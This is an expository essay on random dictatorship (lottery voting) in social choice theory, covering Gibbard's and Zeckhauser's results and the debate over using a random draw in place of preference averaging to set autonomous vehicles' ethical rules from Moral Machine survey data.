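# Random dictatorship for momentous decisions: procedural fairness objections and the case of autonomous vehicles

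## How random dictatorship works and what it guarantees

Random dictatorship, also called random ballot or lottery voting, is a rule for making collective decisions. Every voter writes a first choice on a ballot, an official draws one ballot at random, and the group adopts the option on it. The person who cast that ballot, the drawn voter, decides for everyone. The rule belongs to social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. Work from the 1970s showed that it has a combination of properties that no other voting rule can have, though the philosopher who proved the central theorem thought the rule unattractive.

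Random dictatorship raises the ethical question of whether one randomly drawn person's preferences may settle a matter for a whole society. Few people would object to a group of friends letting one of them, drawn at random, choose where to eat. The ethical rules of autonomous vehicles are a harder case because they would bind everyone on the road, including the many who would have chosen differently. To answer the question, we first need to know what random dictatorship does, and much of that is simple arithmetic.

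### The revolving drum

Richard Zeckhauser (1973), in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, described the rule with an example. Each voter writes a candidate's name on a ballot, the ballots go into a revolving drum to be shuffled, and an official draws one. The candidate named on that ballot wins. He added that it would make no difference if the official instead picked a voter at random and asked that voter to choose. That holds for the self-interested voters in his model, but a conscientious person might choose differently on learning that the decision was theirs alone.

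If *k* of the *m* voters name an option, that option wins with probability *k*/*m*. In a town of 1,000 voters where 550 name A, 300 name B and 150 name C, the options have chances of 55, 30 and 15 per cent, whereas an ordinary count would make A certain to win. Under random dictatorship, an option is certain to win only if every voter names it. A group's chance of having its preferences adopted therefore equals its share of the voters, a property called expected proportional voice here. The voice is proportional only in expectation, because the 150 supporters of C get a 15 per cent chance of deciding the whole outcome rather than 15 per cent of the decision.

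### Why an honest ballot is the best ballot

Zeckhauser came to the rule by asking whether a voting system could do as well as a competitive market, in which people who follow their own interests reach an efficient result and have no reason to disguise what they want. Ordinary elections with three or more candidates fall short of this, because a voter whose favourite has little support may do better by voting for a second choice, and that vote misstates the voter's preference.

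A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever those preferences are and however the others vote. Random dictatorship meets this condition, and the proof takes a few lines. Let vA, vB and vC be the utilities that a voter attaches to victory for A, B and C, and suppose that A is the favourite. If this voter writes B instead of A, one ballot out of *m* has moved. A's chance of winning falls by 1/*m*, B's chance rises by 1/*m*, and C's chance stays where it was. The voter's expected utility, which is the average of the three utilities weighted by their chances, therefore changes by

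(1/*m*)(vB − vA).

Since A is the favourite, vB is smaller than vA, so switching to B is a loss. Switching to C is a loss for the same reason. With 1,000 voters, and utilities of 1 for A and 0.6 for B, switching to B lowers the voter's expected utility by 0.0004. The loss is tiny, but nothing the other voters do can turn it into a gain. The same conclusion follows without algebra. A ballot matters only if it is drawn from the drum, and then it decides the outcome, so a voter should write on it whatever they would choose if they were choosing alone.

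The argument depends on C's chance staying fixed. Zeckhauser calls this feature "probabilistically linear", meaning that moving one ballot from one option to another shifts a fixed amount of probability between those two options and leaves every other chance unchanged. He argued that any system that reliably brings out honest first choices must have this feature. If moving a vote from A to B also lowered C's chance, a voter who slightly preferred A to B but dreaded C would vote for B, and the ballot would no longer reveal the voter's favourite. Third-party supporters face this problem under plurality voting.

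With only two options, nobody gains under majority rule by voting for the one they like less, so encouraging honest voting is no reason to prefer random dictatorship to majority rule.

### Gibbard's theorems

With three or more options, very few voting rules besides the random draw give voters no reason to lie about their preferences. Allan Gibbard, in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite, in a 1975 paper, independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers any rule that takes rankings from the voters and selects a single option without using chance. If such a rule has more than two possible outcomes, then either some voter can sometimes gain by lying, or one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes.

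Four years later, Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, turned to rules that convert voters' rankings into probabilities. He began with three strategy-proof examples. The first is the drawn ballot. The second draws two options at random and lets the voters decide between them by majority vote. Voters gain nothing by lying there either, because in a contest between two options a false ballot can only help the one the voter likes less. The third tosses a coin to choose between these two procedures.

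Gibbard's main theorem is that every strategy-proof rule is a probability mixture, that is, a lottery over simpler rules. Under each simpler rule, either only one voter's ballot matters or the result always comes from one fixed pair of options. Zeckhauser had described an extension of the draw in which voters put several ballots into the drum, most of them for their first choice and fewer for their second and third, and had concluded that only variants of the draw could bring out honest rankings. Gibbard pointed out that his own example, a majority vote on a random pair, refutes this claim if "variants" means systems of that form.

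Gibbard narrowed the possible rules further by requiring Pareto optimality, which here means that an option has no chance of being chosen if every voter prefers the same alternative to it. With at least three options, any strategy-proof rule that meets this requirement is a probability mixture of dictatorships, meaning a lottery over which voter decides. Gibbard credited this corollary to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein.

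The proof first rules out any part of the mixture that confines the result to a fixed pair of options, because all the voters might prefer something outside the pair. Each remaining part depends on one voter's ballot alone, and it must always yield that voter's first choice. If it sometimes yielded the voter's second choice, it would do so even when every voter had the same ranking, because nobody else's ballot affects that part. The group might then adopt an option that everyone liked less than an available alternative. Zeckhauser's extended draw, which adds extra ballots for second and third choices, fails for this reason.

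The corollary permits unequal lotteries, in which one voter might have half the chance of being drawn. If the rule must also treat voters alike, each of the *m* voters must have a 1/*m* chance. To see why, suppose that Ann names A and everyone else names B. A's chance of adoption is then Ann's chance of being drawn. If Ann and Ben exchange ballots, A's chance becomes Ben's chance of being drawn. A rule that treats voters alike must give A the same chance in both cases, so Ann and Ben must have equal chances. The same argument applies to every pair of voters. *Manipulation in Elections* (2011) proves the combined result using only a weak form of strategy-proofness. The proof covers both a fixed set of voters and Roger Myerson's Poisson model, in which the number of voters is uncertain.

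With three or more options, random dictatorship is the only rule that is strategy-proof, never selects an option that everyone likes less than another, and treats all voters alike. In a survey of social choice with lotteries, Brandt calls random dictatorships the most studied functions of this kind.

Gibbard took the theorem as bad news. He called his three examples "unattractive" and considered every mixture of the kind he described "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". He gave no argument for this judgment. The proof establishes which rules are strategy-proof, so a reader who finds drawing a ballot at random acceptable can still accept the whole proof.

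The theorem also assumes that voters rank the options without ties. If voters can be indifferent, other strategy-proof rules are possible. In one, a fixed dictator chooses first, and if several options tie as the dictator's favourite, a second voter, whom Gibbard calls the "prime henchman", chooses among them. But Gibbard showed that every strategy-proof rule that allows indifference still coincides with one of his mixtures whenever no voter is indifferent.

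### A compromise that both voters prefer

The efficiency in Sonnenschein's corollary is weaker than it may sound, as Zeckhauser had already shown with an example of two voters and three options. Each voter's utility is 1 for their favourite option and 0 for their least favourite. A utility of 0.9 means that the voter finds getting that option for certain as good as a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of their favourite and a 10 per cent chance of their least favourite.

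| | A | B | C | Expected utility of the draw | Utility of adopting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Voter 1 writes A and voter 2 writes C. The draw selects A or C with probability one half each, and B has no chance because neither voter wrote it. Each voter's expected utility is half of 1 plus half of 0, which is 0.5. Adopting B would give each of them 0.9.

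The example is compatible with Gibbard's result because the two concern different moments. Judged ex post, after the draw, the outcome is always Pareto-optimal. If A wins, any move away from A harms voter 1, and if C wins, any move away from C harms voter 2. Judged ex ante, before the draw, the lottery between A and C is not Pareto-optimal, since both voters would prefer B to the lottery. Zeckhauser illustrated the difference with two cautious people who each have $10,000 in the bank. Forcing them to stake their savings against each other on a coin toss would make both worse off ex ante. Yet the final state, with $20,000 for one and nothing for the other, is Pareto-optimal ex post, because the loser can gain only by taking money from the winner.

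Gibbard proved that, with at least three options, the only rule that is both strategy-proof and efficient ex ante is rule by one fixed dictator. His proof generalises the compromise example. In a version with ten voters, each has an equal chance of being drawn. One likes X best and the other nine like Z best, and each side gives its own favourite a utility of 1 and the other's a utility of 0. The draw is then worth 0.1 to the one voter and 0.9 to each of the nine. A compromise Y worth 0.2 to the one and 0.95 to each of the nine would be better for all ten, but the draw can never select it. One can construct such a compromise whenever at least two voters have some chance of being drawn, however unequal their chances.

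The voters in the original example would need a binding agreement to reach B. If both wrote B, both would get 0.9. If voter 1 alone writes B, voter 1's expected utility falls from 0.5 to 0.45, while voter 2's rises to 0.95. If voter 2 has promised to write B, voter 1 still does better by writing A, which yields 0.95 instead of 0.9. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best individual choice leaves both worse off than cooperation would. Strategy-proofness means that no voter acting alone can gain by writing anything other than their favorite. It holds here, and it is why each voter has a reason to break a non-binding agreement.

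The underlying problem is that first-choice ballots don't show how strongly voters prefer one option to another. If B were worth 0.1 to each voter instead of 0.9, both would vote the same way, but the draw would be better than choosing B, at 0.5 against 0.1. Full rankings would not help, because they would also be the same in both cases.

Zeckhauser therefore considered ballots on which voters state how strongly they feel. He used an example with one voter and three options to show that such ballots can be honest, but only if the outcome is inefficient. The voter reports a value *z*, between 0 and 1, for the middle option. The favourite then receives a probability of 0.6 − 0.05*z*², the middle option 0.25 + 0.1*z*, and the worst option the remainder. The voter does best by reporting *z* truthfully, but the worst option keeps a chance of at least 10 per cent even though the only voter ranks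 it last. Zeckhauser argued that any rule that elicits honest intensities must have a similar flaw. He concluded that no voting system based on self-interested ballots can guarantee an outcome that is both nondictatorial, in a special sense he devised for decisions of great consequence, and Pareto-optimal ex ante.

### Fixed and drawn dictators

In these theorems, "dictatorship" is a technical term for a rule under which one voter's first choice always prevails. The definition leaves out how that voter got this power, which matters a great deal ethically. A fixed dictator has the power before anyone votes and keeps it for the next decision. Everyone else can predict that their ballots won't affect the result, and anyone who wants to influence it knows whom to flatter or bribe. Under random dictatorship, each of the *m* voters has a 1/*m* chance of being decisive, nobody can identify the decisive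 voter in advance, and a new draw would probably select a different one.

Once the official has drawn a ballot from the drum, random dictatorship is much harder to distinguish from a fixed dictatorship. That ballot alone decides the outcome, just as it would if a fixed dictator had the same tastes. Whether the rule is dictatorial in any objectionable sense thus depends on whether one judges it before the draw (ex ante) or after it (ex post), and people who argue about it without saying which are likely to misunderstand each other.

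The case for the rule rests largely on the ex ante view and on procedural fairness, which is the fairness of how a group reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result. The philosopher John Rawls described a stronger notion, pure procedural justice, in which a fair procedure makes any outcome fair, provided that people have followed the procedure properly. Lotteries are the standard example. When several people have an equal claim to something that only one of them can have, and they draw lots for it, the losers have no complaint against the result. Defending random dictatorship in the same way requires holding that an equal chance of deciding is a fair form of say, which is disputed, and that there is no independent standard by which the drawn voter's choice could be wrong. The second assumption is much harder to accept for a rule that determines who bears a risk of death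 than for a choice of restaurant.

### Lottery voting for legislatures

The idea of using random dictatorship in politics is about as old as the mathematical work on it. Robert Paul Wolff (1970) and Bruce Ackerman (1980) briefly discussed deciding issues by drawing a ballot. The legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar then worked out a version for electing legislators, as a thought experiment, in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (1984). Citizens would vote in local districts much as they do now, and one ballot drawn at random in each district would determine the winner. A candidate with 60 per cent of the vote would have a 60 per cent chance of winning the seat.

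Amar was concerned about minorities that lose almost everywhere. Under majority voting, a group with a tenth of the electorate may never elect anyone, and those who draw the district boundaries can dilute its vote further. Lottery voting would give every citizen in a district the same chance of determining the outcome, and redrawing equally populous districts could not change the number of seats a party should expect. Supporters of small parties could also vote for them without helping the candidate they liked least, which is the honesty argument applied to elections. Zeckhauser had observed that strict proportional representation is the closest legislative equivalent of the draw, though an imperfect one. *Lottery Voting* (Amar, 1995) later returned to the plan with a twirling drum much like Zeckhauser's.

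Much of the plan's appeal comes from its many draws, which even out the luck. Amar calculated that in a legislature of 100 seats, a party with 5 per cent of the vote in every district would have about a 90 per cent chance of winning between two and eight seats, and would be left without a seat less than once in 166 elections. The legislators would then decide policy by majority vote. Amar considered lottery voting workable only for choosing representatives, and disagreed with Wolff and Ackerman on this point. When a society uses the rule to decide a single issue, there is only one draw, so a minority of 5 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of getting everything it wants and a 95 per cent chance of getting nothing.

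## Why random dictatorship was suggested for autonomous vehicles

Computer scientists proposed that an autonomous vehicle facing an unavoidable accident should follow the average of the public's moral preferences, which they estimated from a very large online survey. In 2023, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University showed that averaging can give a minority less influence than its size warrants and can reward people for misreporting their preferences. They discussed random dictatorship as an alternative because it has neither fault, but they also had reservations about it.

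### The Moral Machine survey

The survey was the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom an autonomous vehicle should kill when its brakes had failed. According to Inside Science, scientists launched it in 2016 and gathered nearly 40 million decisions over 18 months. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) counted 2.3 million respondents. They came from 233 countries, dependencies and territories, and the site was eventually available in ten languages.

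Each question showed two outcomes, one if the vehicle stayed on course and one if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the one they preferred. In one example, the vehicle had to kill either a group of pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a female doctor and a cat, or a group of passengers, including an elderly couple and a girl. Death was the only harm in the questions.

A session had 13 questions. Six comparisons appeared twice each: humans against pets, people of higher perceived social value against those of lower, women against men, younger against older people, fitter against less fit people, and a larger group against a smaller one. The remaining question combined characters at random. The software also varied whether the vehicle had to swerve to spare a group, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Even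 without the random questions, there were about 26 million possible scenarios.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an elderly one, averaged over the other features that varied. They also had weaker preferences for sparing women over men and executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues did not endorse ranking people in this way, and they noted that a German ethics commission had rejected any distinction based on personal features such as age.

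The averages hide differences between countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia than in one made up largely of Latin American countries and places with French influence. Differences by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion were small. When the researchers split respondents in two by any of these characteristics, both halves had the same preference on every factor and differed only in its strength.

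Respondents chose whether to take part, so they were not a representative sample. Zhang and Conitzer (2019), in *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents' Judgments*, noted that the team had been open about prioritizing the site's popularity over other aims, and that critics had often attacked the project for posing an unrealistic problem. Zhang and Conitzer replied that self-driving cars will still have to trade one person's risk against another's, for instance when deciding how aggressively to merge into a lane.

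### From millions of answers to one set of weights

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used the survey data to build a system that could make such choices itself. Ethicists have argued for centuries without agreeing on principles that an engineer could program into a machine. The researchers proposed relying on the public's combined opinion instead, but only when no technical solution could avoid the dilemma and no law settled it.

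The system describes each outcome by 23 features, including the number of victims, the number of each type of character, and whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians. For each participant it estimates a preference vector, which is a list of weights for how much each feature counts for that person. An outcome's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Because people are not perfectly consistent, the system uses a model in which a participant usually picks the higher-scoring outcome, and does so more often when the gap between the scores is larger. It then finds the weights that make the participant's answers most probable.

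The system combines the participants' preferences by taking the mean of their vectors, a method called preference averaging here. The vehicle then picks whichever outcome scores higher under the averaged weights. Suppose that Carla's weights are −1 for each person killed and a further −0.6 for each pedestrian among them, while Dev's are −1 and −0.1. The vehicle must kill either three passengers or two pedestrians. Carla scores killing the passengers at −3 and killing the pedestrians at −3.2, so she would sacrifice the passengers. Dev's scores are −3 and −2.2, so he would sacrifice the pedestrians. The averaged weights are −1 and −0.35, which give scores of −3 and −2.7, so the vehicle kills the pedestrians. The result matches Dev's preference because his two scores differ by 0.8, while Carla's differ by only 0.2.

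Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the vectors of 1,303,778 participants, who had made 18,254,285 comparisons in total. They did this in advance because a vehicle in an emergency has only a split second to act, which is too short to run a million separate models. They also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once a single averaged model stands for the whole population. The highest-scoring outcome is among the winners under any rule that meets some weak conditions, as most common rules do. That theorem takes the averaged model as given, so it does not show whether the averaging was fair to the participants.

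The researchers tested the averaged model by comparing its choices with the result of a vote among the individual models, which they estimated by sampling. Over 3,000 test dilemmas, the two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two possible outcomes and 95.1 per cent of the time when there were ten. The vote used the Borda count, which awards points according to an option's place in each ranking. With two options this amounts to majority rule, so the averaged model chose the option with less support in about 2 per cent of the two-outcome tests.

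Noothigattu and colleagues presented the system as a proof of concept and acknowledged several weaknesses. Participants may not have thought hard about their answers. The average participant made about 14 comparisons, which may be too few to estimate a person's weights accurately. The survey also included gender and profession, which perhaps should not affect who lives, and left out probabilities and nonfatal injuries.

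Later work responded to some of these weaknesses. One group of researchers improved the predictions by assuming that participants' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help to estimate each person's weights. Another group, which included some of the original researchers, applied the approach to a Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared organisations that might receive donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy.

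*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) also used the Moral Machine data, to test voting rules that aim to give each group influence in proportion to its size over a series of decisions. In 84 per cent of rounds in a small experiment, a single model trained on everyone's answers made the same choice as approval voting, which picks the option with the most approvals. The model and approval voting each matched the five proportional rules less often than they matched each other.

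### Why averaging gives a minority less than its share

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines preference averaging in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The population consists of a majority and a minority, whose share *a* is below one half. Everyone in a group has the same preference vector. Every vector has length 1, so only its direction matters and nobody can gain influence by reporting larger weights. The angle between the two groups' vectors measures their disagreement, from 0 degrees (complete agreement) to 180 degrees (complete disagreement).

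A contested case is a choice between two outcomes on which the majority and the minority disagree. The model assumes that the difference between the two outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction. The proportion of contested cases is then the angle between the groups divided by 180 degrees, so groups at right angles disagree in half of all cases.

The averaged vector lies between the two groups' vectors, closer to the majority's. If φ is the angle between the groups and ψ is the angle between the averaged vector and the majority's, then

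tan ψ = *a* sin φ / (1 − *a* + *a* cos φ),

and the minority wins a proportion ψ/φ of the contested cases. For a 30 per cent minority at right angles to the majority, tan ψ is 0.3/0.7, which makes ψ about 23.2 degrees. Dividing by 90 gives 25.8 per cent. Feffer and colleagues plot the general relationship, and the figures below are a separate calculation from their model for a 30 per cent minority that reports honestly.

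| Angle between the groups | Contested cases as a share of all cases | Contested cases won by the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 16.7% | 29.6% |
| 90 degrees | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150 degrees | 83.3% | 12.5% |

The minority always gets less than 30 per cent, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. The example of Carla and Dev helps to explain why. In a contested case, each group's vector favours a different outcome by some margin, and averaging weights these margins by group size. A 30 per cent minority therefore wins only if its margin is more than about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) the majority's.

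When the groups have similar vectors, they disagree only about close calls. The ratio between their small margins varies widely from case to case, and the minority's margin is large enough to win almost 30 per cent of the time. When the groups are nearly opposed, a case that matters a lot to one usually matters about as much to the other, so their margins are similar and the larger group wins. When the vectors are 180 degrees apart, the margins are always equal, so the minority never wins.

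Averaging is still better for the minority than a majority vote on each case, because in this model the minority would lose every vote. The cases the minority wins under averaging are also those where its preference is strongest relative to the majority's. The calculation leaves out this advantage because it counts every contested case equally.

### Why misreporting helps the majority

The figures in the table assume that everyone reports honestly, but under averaging a group can exaggerate its position to pull the average closer to what it really wants. Feffer and colleagues therefore treat the two groups as players in a game, in which each chooses a vector to report. They look for a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of reports where neither group could do better by changing only its own report.

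In this game, the majority can always find a report that makes the average point exactly where it wants, whatever the minority reports. The minority can turn the average away from the majority's reported vector by at most arcsin(*a*/(1 − *a*)), where *a* is the minority's share. For a 30 per cent minority, this is about 25.4 degrees. To turn the average that far, the minority must report a vector at right angles to the resulting average.

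In a stable pair, the minority reports a vector at right angles to the majority's true one, and the majority tilts its own report 25.4 degrees the other way. The minority's report shifts the average sideways by 0.3, and the majority's report shifts it back by 0.7 × 3/7, which is also 0.3. The average therefore points in the majority's true direction, and the majority wins every contested case.

A stable pair of reports exists only if the angle between the groups' true vectors is below 180 degrees minus arcsin(*a*/(1 − *a*)), where *a* is the minority's share. The limit is about 173.6 degrees for a 10 per cent minority, 154.6 degrees for a 30 per cent minority and 125.1 degrees for a 45 per cent minority, so instability mainly affects groups that are similar in size and strongly opposed. Beyond the limit, the majority tilts its report so far away from the minority on one side that the minority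 does better by pulling the average around the other way. The majority would then want to reverse its tilt, and the minority would want to switch sides again, so the two groups would never settle on their reports.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group would not need to conspire, because they all want the same result and a report that is best for the group is also best for each member. But they would have to know the relative sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Visitors playing an online game had little reason to work this out. People would have more reason if a regulator announced that the result would govern every vehicle on the road.

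### How far the model carries over

Real populations do not divide into two uniform groups. Feffer and colleagues say that variation within groups would not eliminate the problems, but they do not analyze it. They also use vectors with two dimensions, whereas the Moral Machine vectors have 23. In an appendix, they argue that this simplification matters little because, with more features, any stable pair of reports would still lie in the plane containing the two groups' true vectors.

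The assumption that cases are evenly spread matters more. If the minority felt strongly about most contested cases and the majority hardly cared about them, an honest minority could win more than its share under averaging. There is no reason to expect the symmetry that the model requires, either in accidents on real roads or in the Moral Machine's questions, which its designers built around six chosen comparisons.

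The size of the shortfall also depends on how far apart real groups are. If two groups' weights all have the same signs, their vectors are at most 90 degrees apart. Men and women lean the same way on every factor, as do religious and less religious people, which suggests that such groups are within that range. At 90 degrees, the shortfall from averaging would be about four percentage points for an honest 30 per cent minority. A minority defined by its moral views, such as people who reject any preference for the young, could be much further from the majority.

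### What drawing one person's preferences would change

Random dictatorship would pick one participant at random and have the vehicles use that person's preference vector in every case. Feffer and colleagues write that this method "solves all problems related to averaging aggregation".

Expected proportional voice corrects the minority's shortfall, because a 30 per cent minority can expect to win 30 per cent of contested cases, whatever the angle between the groups. This does not depend on the model's simplifications, so it holds no matter how varied the participants are or how unevenly the cases are spread.

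Random dictatorship is also strategy-proof, meaning that a participant can do no better than to report the weights they actually want the vehicle to follow. Under averaging, every report shifts the common result, so participants can gain by exaggerating. Feffer and colleagues also considered median rules, one of which likewise gives individuals no reason to lie, but in their model the majority wins every contested case under that rule.

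Switching from averaging to a random draw raises a minority's expected share of contested cases most when the groups are strongly opposed, but that is also when losing the draw would be worst for it. If the groups are 30 degrees apart and everyone is honest, averaging already gives a 30 per cent minority 29.6 per cent of contested cases. The draw would add only 0.4 percentage points in expectation, and the minority would then win either all the contested cases or, with a 70 per cent chance, none. At 150 degrees, the draw would raise its expected share from 12.5 to 30 per cent if people are honest, and from zero to 30 per cent if they play the stable pair of reports.

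### Three reservations

Feffer and colleagues described these advantages but did not recommend random dictatorship. They concluded that no voting rule was likely to reconcile conflicting values by itself, and that people might also need ways to debate their differences. They gave three reservations about the draw in a single paragraph, all taken from earlier writers.

The first reservation, attributed to Gibbard, is that the draw leaves "too much to chance" and ignores everyone except the drawn voter. These are separate complaints, because a fixed dictatorship ignores everyone but the dictator without involving chance, while a majority vote between two randomly drawn options involves chance but counts everyone's ballot.

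Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, showed that any rule that respects unanimity and does not leave "too much" to chance, in a sense he defined, is either dictatorial or open to manipulation. Answering the complaint about chance by reducing its role therefore means giving up some of what made the draw attractive.

Ignoring everyone but the drawn voter also creates a practical problem for vehicles, because that person's weights would be estimated from noisy answers. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of this noise to cancel out when they combined more than a million participants, but it would not cancel out for a single voter. In their simulations with 20 artificial voters, the group's choice based on estimated weights matched its choice based on true weights 84.3 per cent of the time when each voter had made 30 comparisons,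 and 92.4 per cent of the time with 100. The average Moral Machine participant made about 14. Feffer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people can report their weights directly. In practice, an official could ask the drawn voter many more questions before installing that person's weights.

Feffer and colleagues also worry that random dictatorship may be unsuitable for what Zeckhauser called "momentous social decisions", where it seems wrong for one person's preferences to override those of many. They say the ethics of autonomous vehicles "may be one such decision", but do not explain what makes a decision momentous. Rules for autonomous vehicles could qualify because they concern life and death, because they bind everyone on the road, or because they would be hard to reverse.

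The last reservation concerns procedural fairness. Feffer and colleagues, citing a 2015 paper by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and others, observe that people may have more confidence in the preferences of their colleagues than in those of a random member of the population. The draw might therefore be procedurally unfair even though it gives a minority a proportional voice in expectation. In a plain-language summary of the research, Feffer (2023) writes that participants may dislike "being at the mercy of someone they do not know", even if the method is mathematically fair. But people's comfort with a procedure doesn't establish whether it is fair, so the objection needs some account of what a fair procedure requires beyond an equal chance of deciding.

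## Zeckhauser on momentous decisions and outcomes that serve one side

Zeckhauser's 1973 paper criticises random dictatorship as inefficient. The phrase "momentous social decisions" appears a little later in the paper, where he explains what he means by a dictatorial outcome. Feffer and colleagues turned that explanation into an objection to random dictatorship. The objection deserves an answer regardless of who made it, but it counts against random dictatorship in particular only if people judge the result after the draw and a compromise was available that the draw did not produce.

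### What Zeckhauser asked of a grand decision

Zeckhauser mentioned momentous decisions after he had concluded that schemes like the random dictator system "perform terribly inefficiently" and had moved on to majority rule. He then set out two standards for the rest of the paper: an outcome should be Pareto optimal, and it should not be dictatorial, a word he admitted people could interpret in various ways.

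Zeckhauser needed the second standard because rule by one fixed dictator satisfies the first. To exclude such rule, he offered a definition of "dictatorial" that "enables me to achieve my other results", and added that readers might find other definitions that work equally well.

Zeckhauser thought that when a group is choosing one candidate or settling one question, it might be "perfectly acceptable" to give some people everything they want and others little or nothing. He thought that this justifies logrolling, in which groups trade votes so that each gets its way on the issues it cares about most. But some decisions have much greater consequences. His extreme case is a "grand social decision" that selects one point from all possible social states and so fixes everything about the society. For decisions of this sort, he wanted outcomes to reflect more than one person's preferences. He extended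 this requirement to a long series of smaller decisions, because together they also determine a single social state.

The ethical rules of autonomous vehicles are far from this extreme case. They don't change taxes, schools or courts, and by Zeckhauser's own contrast they look more like one question among many. People may still have good reasons to worry about letting one person decide these rules, but those reasons can't rest on his example of a grand decision.

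### Best for one side and worst for the other

Zeckhauser used the term "Pareto-terrible" to define a dictatorial outcome. An outcome is Pareto-terrible for a group if there is an alternative that every member prefers to it, and if any alternative that is worse for one member is better for another. For a single person, the Pareto-terrible outcome is the one they like least. A voting scheme is dictatorial, for a given set of preferences, if it selects an outcome that is Pareto-optimal for some of the voters and Pareto-terrible for the rest.

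Zeckhauser's definition of a dictatorial outcome concerns results, whereas Gibbard's theorems concern who decides. *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) notes that random dictatorship is not dictatorial in the usual sense, because no single voter always decides. Gibbard pointed out that Zeckhauser's condition is much more demanding than his own. He explained that, with two voters, an outcome is dictatorial in Zeckhauser's sense if it is one voter's first choice and the other's last.

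In the example from the first section, voter 1 likes A best and C least, voter 2 has the opposite preferences, and both give the compromise B a utility of 0.9. After the draw, either A or C has won. One voter has their best outcome and the other their worst, so the result is dictatorial. Before the draw, each voter has an even chance of their best and worst outcomes, which both prefer to certain victory for the other side. The lottery is therefore not terrible for either voter, and it is not dictatorial.

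Zeckhauser said when he introduced lotteries that he judged outcomes before the draw, and a later example shows that he did the same for dictatorial outcomes. In it, Voter 1 has utilities of either 1, 0.6 and 0 or 1, 0.7 and 0 for A, B and C, and Voter 2 has utilities of 0, 0.35 and 1. Zeckhauser considered the possible lotteries over the three options and excluded two outcomes as dictatorial, certain victory for A and certain victory for C. He did not exclude lotteries that give both A and C a chance, although random dictatorship produces such a lottery here.

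If voter 1 values B at 0.6, the draw meets both of Zeckhauser's standards, since no other lottery would be better for both voters. If voter 1 values B at 0.7, the draw is still not dictatorial, but it is inefficient because both voters would do better with a lottery that gives B a 75 per cent chance and C a 25 per cent chance. That lottery would be worth 0.525 to voter 1 and about 0.513 to voter 2, while the draw is worth 0.5 to each.

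In the original example, where B is worth 0.9 to both voters, the draw is Pareto-terrible for the two together under this definition, though it is not terrible for either alone. Both would prefer B, and no available outcome would make one worse off without helping the other. The draw treats the voters equally but serves both badly, which is the inefficiency Zeckhauser complained about.

Zeckhauser's wording gives the later objection some support. He wrote that "we should like to observe outcomes" showing that several people's preferences had counted, but the result of a lottery doesn't show that a lottery was held. Someone who takes "observe" seriously will judge the draw ex post, as Feffer and colleagues seem to do when they worry about one person's preferences overriding those of many.

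### Majority rule under the same definition

When there are only two options, majority rule does no better than random dictatorship if people judge the result ex post. Suppose that seven voters prefer X and three prefer Y. Majority rule selects X, which is the best outcome for the seven and the worst for the three, so X is dictatorial by Zeckhauser's definition. Selecting Y would be dictatorial too. Only a lottery, such as random dictatorship, can avoid this, and only if people judge it before the draw. Majority rule is dictatorial ex ante as well as ex post.

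The definition does not depend on how many people want each outcome. If 99 people want X and one wants Y, selecting X is just as dictatorial as selecting Y. Most people would find it far worse to overrule 99 people than one, and this is probably what troubles critics of the draw. But that objection requires a further principle, that the number of disappointed people matters.

That principle does favour majority rule. With a 30 per cent minority, a majority vote disappoints 30 per cent of voters. The draw disappoints 30 per cent if it picks a member of the majority and 70 per cent if it picks a member of the minority, an average of 42 per cent. But the same figures apply to a choice of restaurant, so they support majority rule in general rather than for momentous decisions in particular. Anyone who values expected proportional voice has already decided that it is worth some extra disappointment.

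The draw has a more distinctive weakness when there is a third option. Suppose that 51 voters share voter 1's preferences from the original example and 49 share voter 2's. All 100 value B at 0.9, but random dictatorship can never select it because nobody ranks it first. Counting first choices would not select B either, and A would be certain to win. A rule that let voters approve of more than one option could select B. The complaint about one-sided outcomes is therefore a reason to prefer rules that can select a compromise, which ordinary majority voting cannot always do.

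### The argument in five premises

Neither Zeckhauser nor Feffer and colleagues set out the objection in full. Its strongest version is this:

1. The decision is momentous.
2. When a decision is momentous, people should judge a voting rule by the outcome it actually produces, and not just by the chances it gave them beforehand.
3. Judged in this way, an outcome that is best for one side and worst for another is unacceptable if a compromise was available.
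4. A compromise is available in this case, and some other workable rule would find it.
5. Random dictatorship would probably miss the compromise.

It follows that a society should not use random dictatorship for the decision.

Premise 5 usually holds. If 40 per cent of voters rank A first, 40 per cent rank C first and 20 per cent rank the compromise B first, B will lose the draw four times out of five. In a large population, some people will probably rank the compromise first, so it will have some chance, but that chance will usually be small because many people find a compromise acceptable and few find it ideal.

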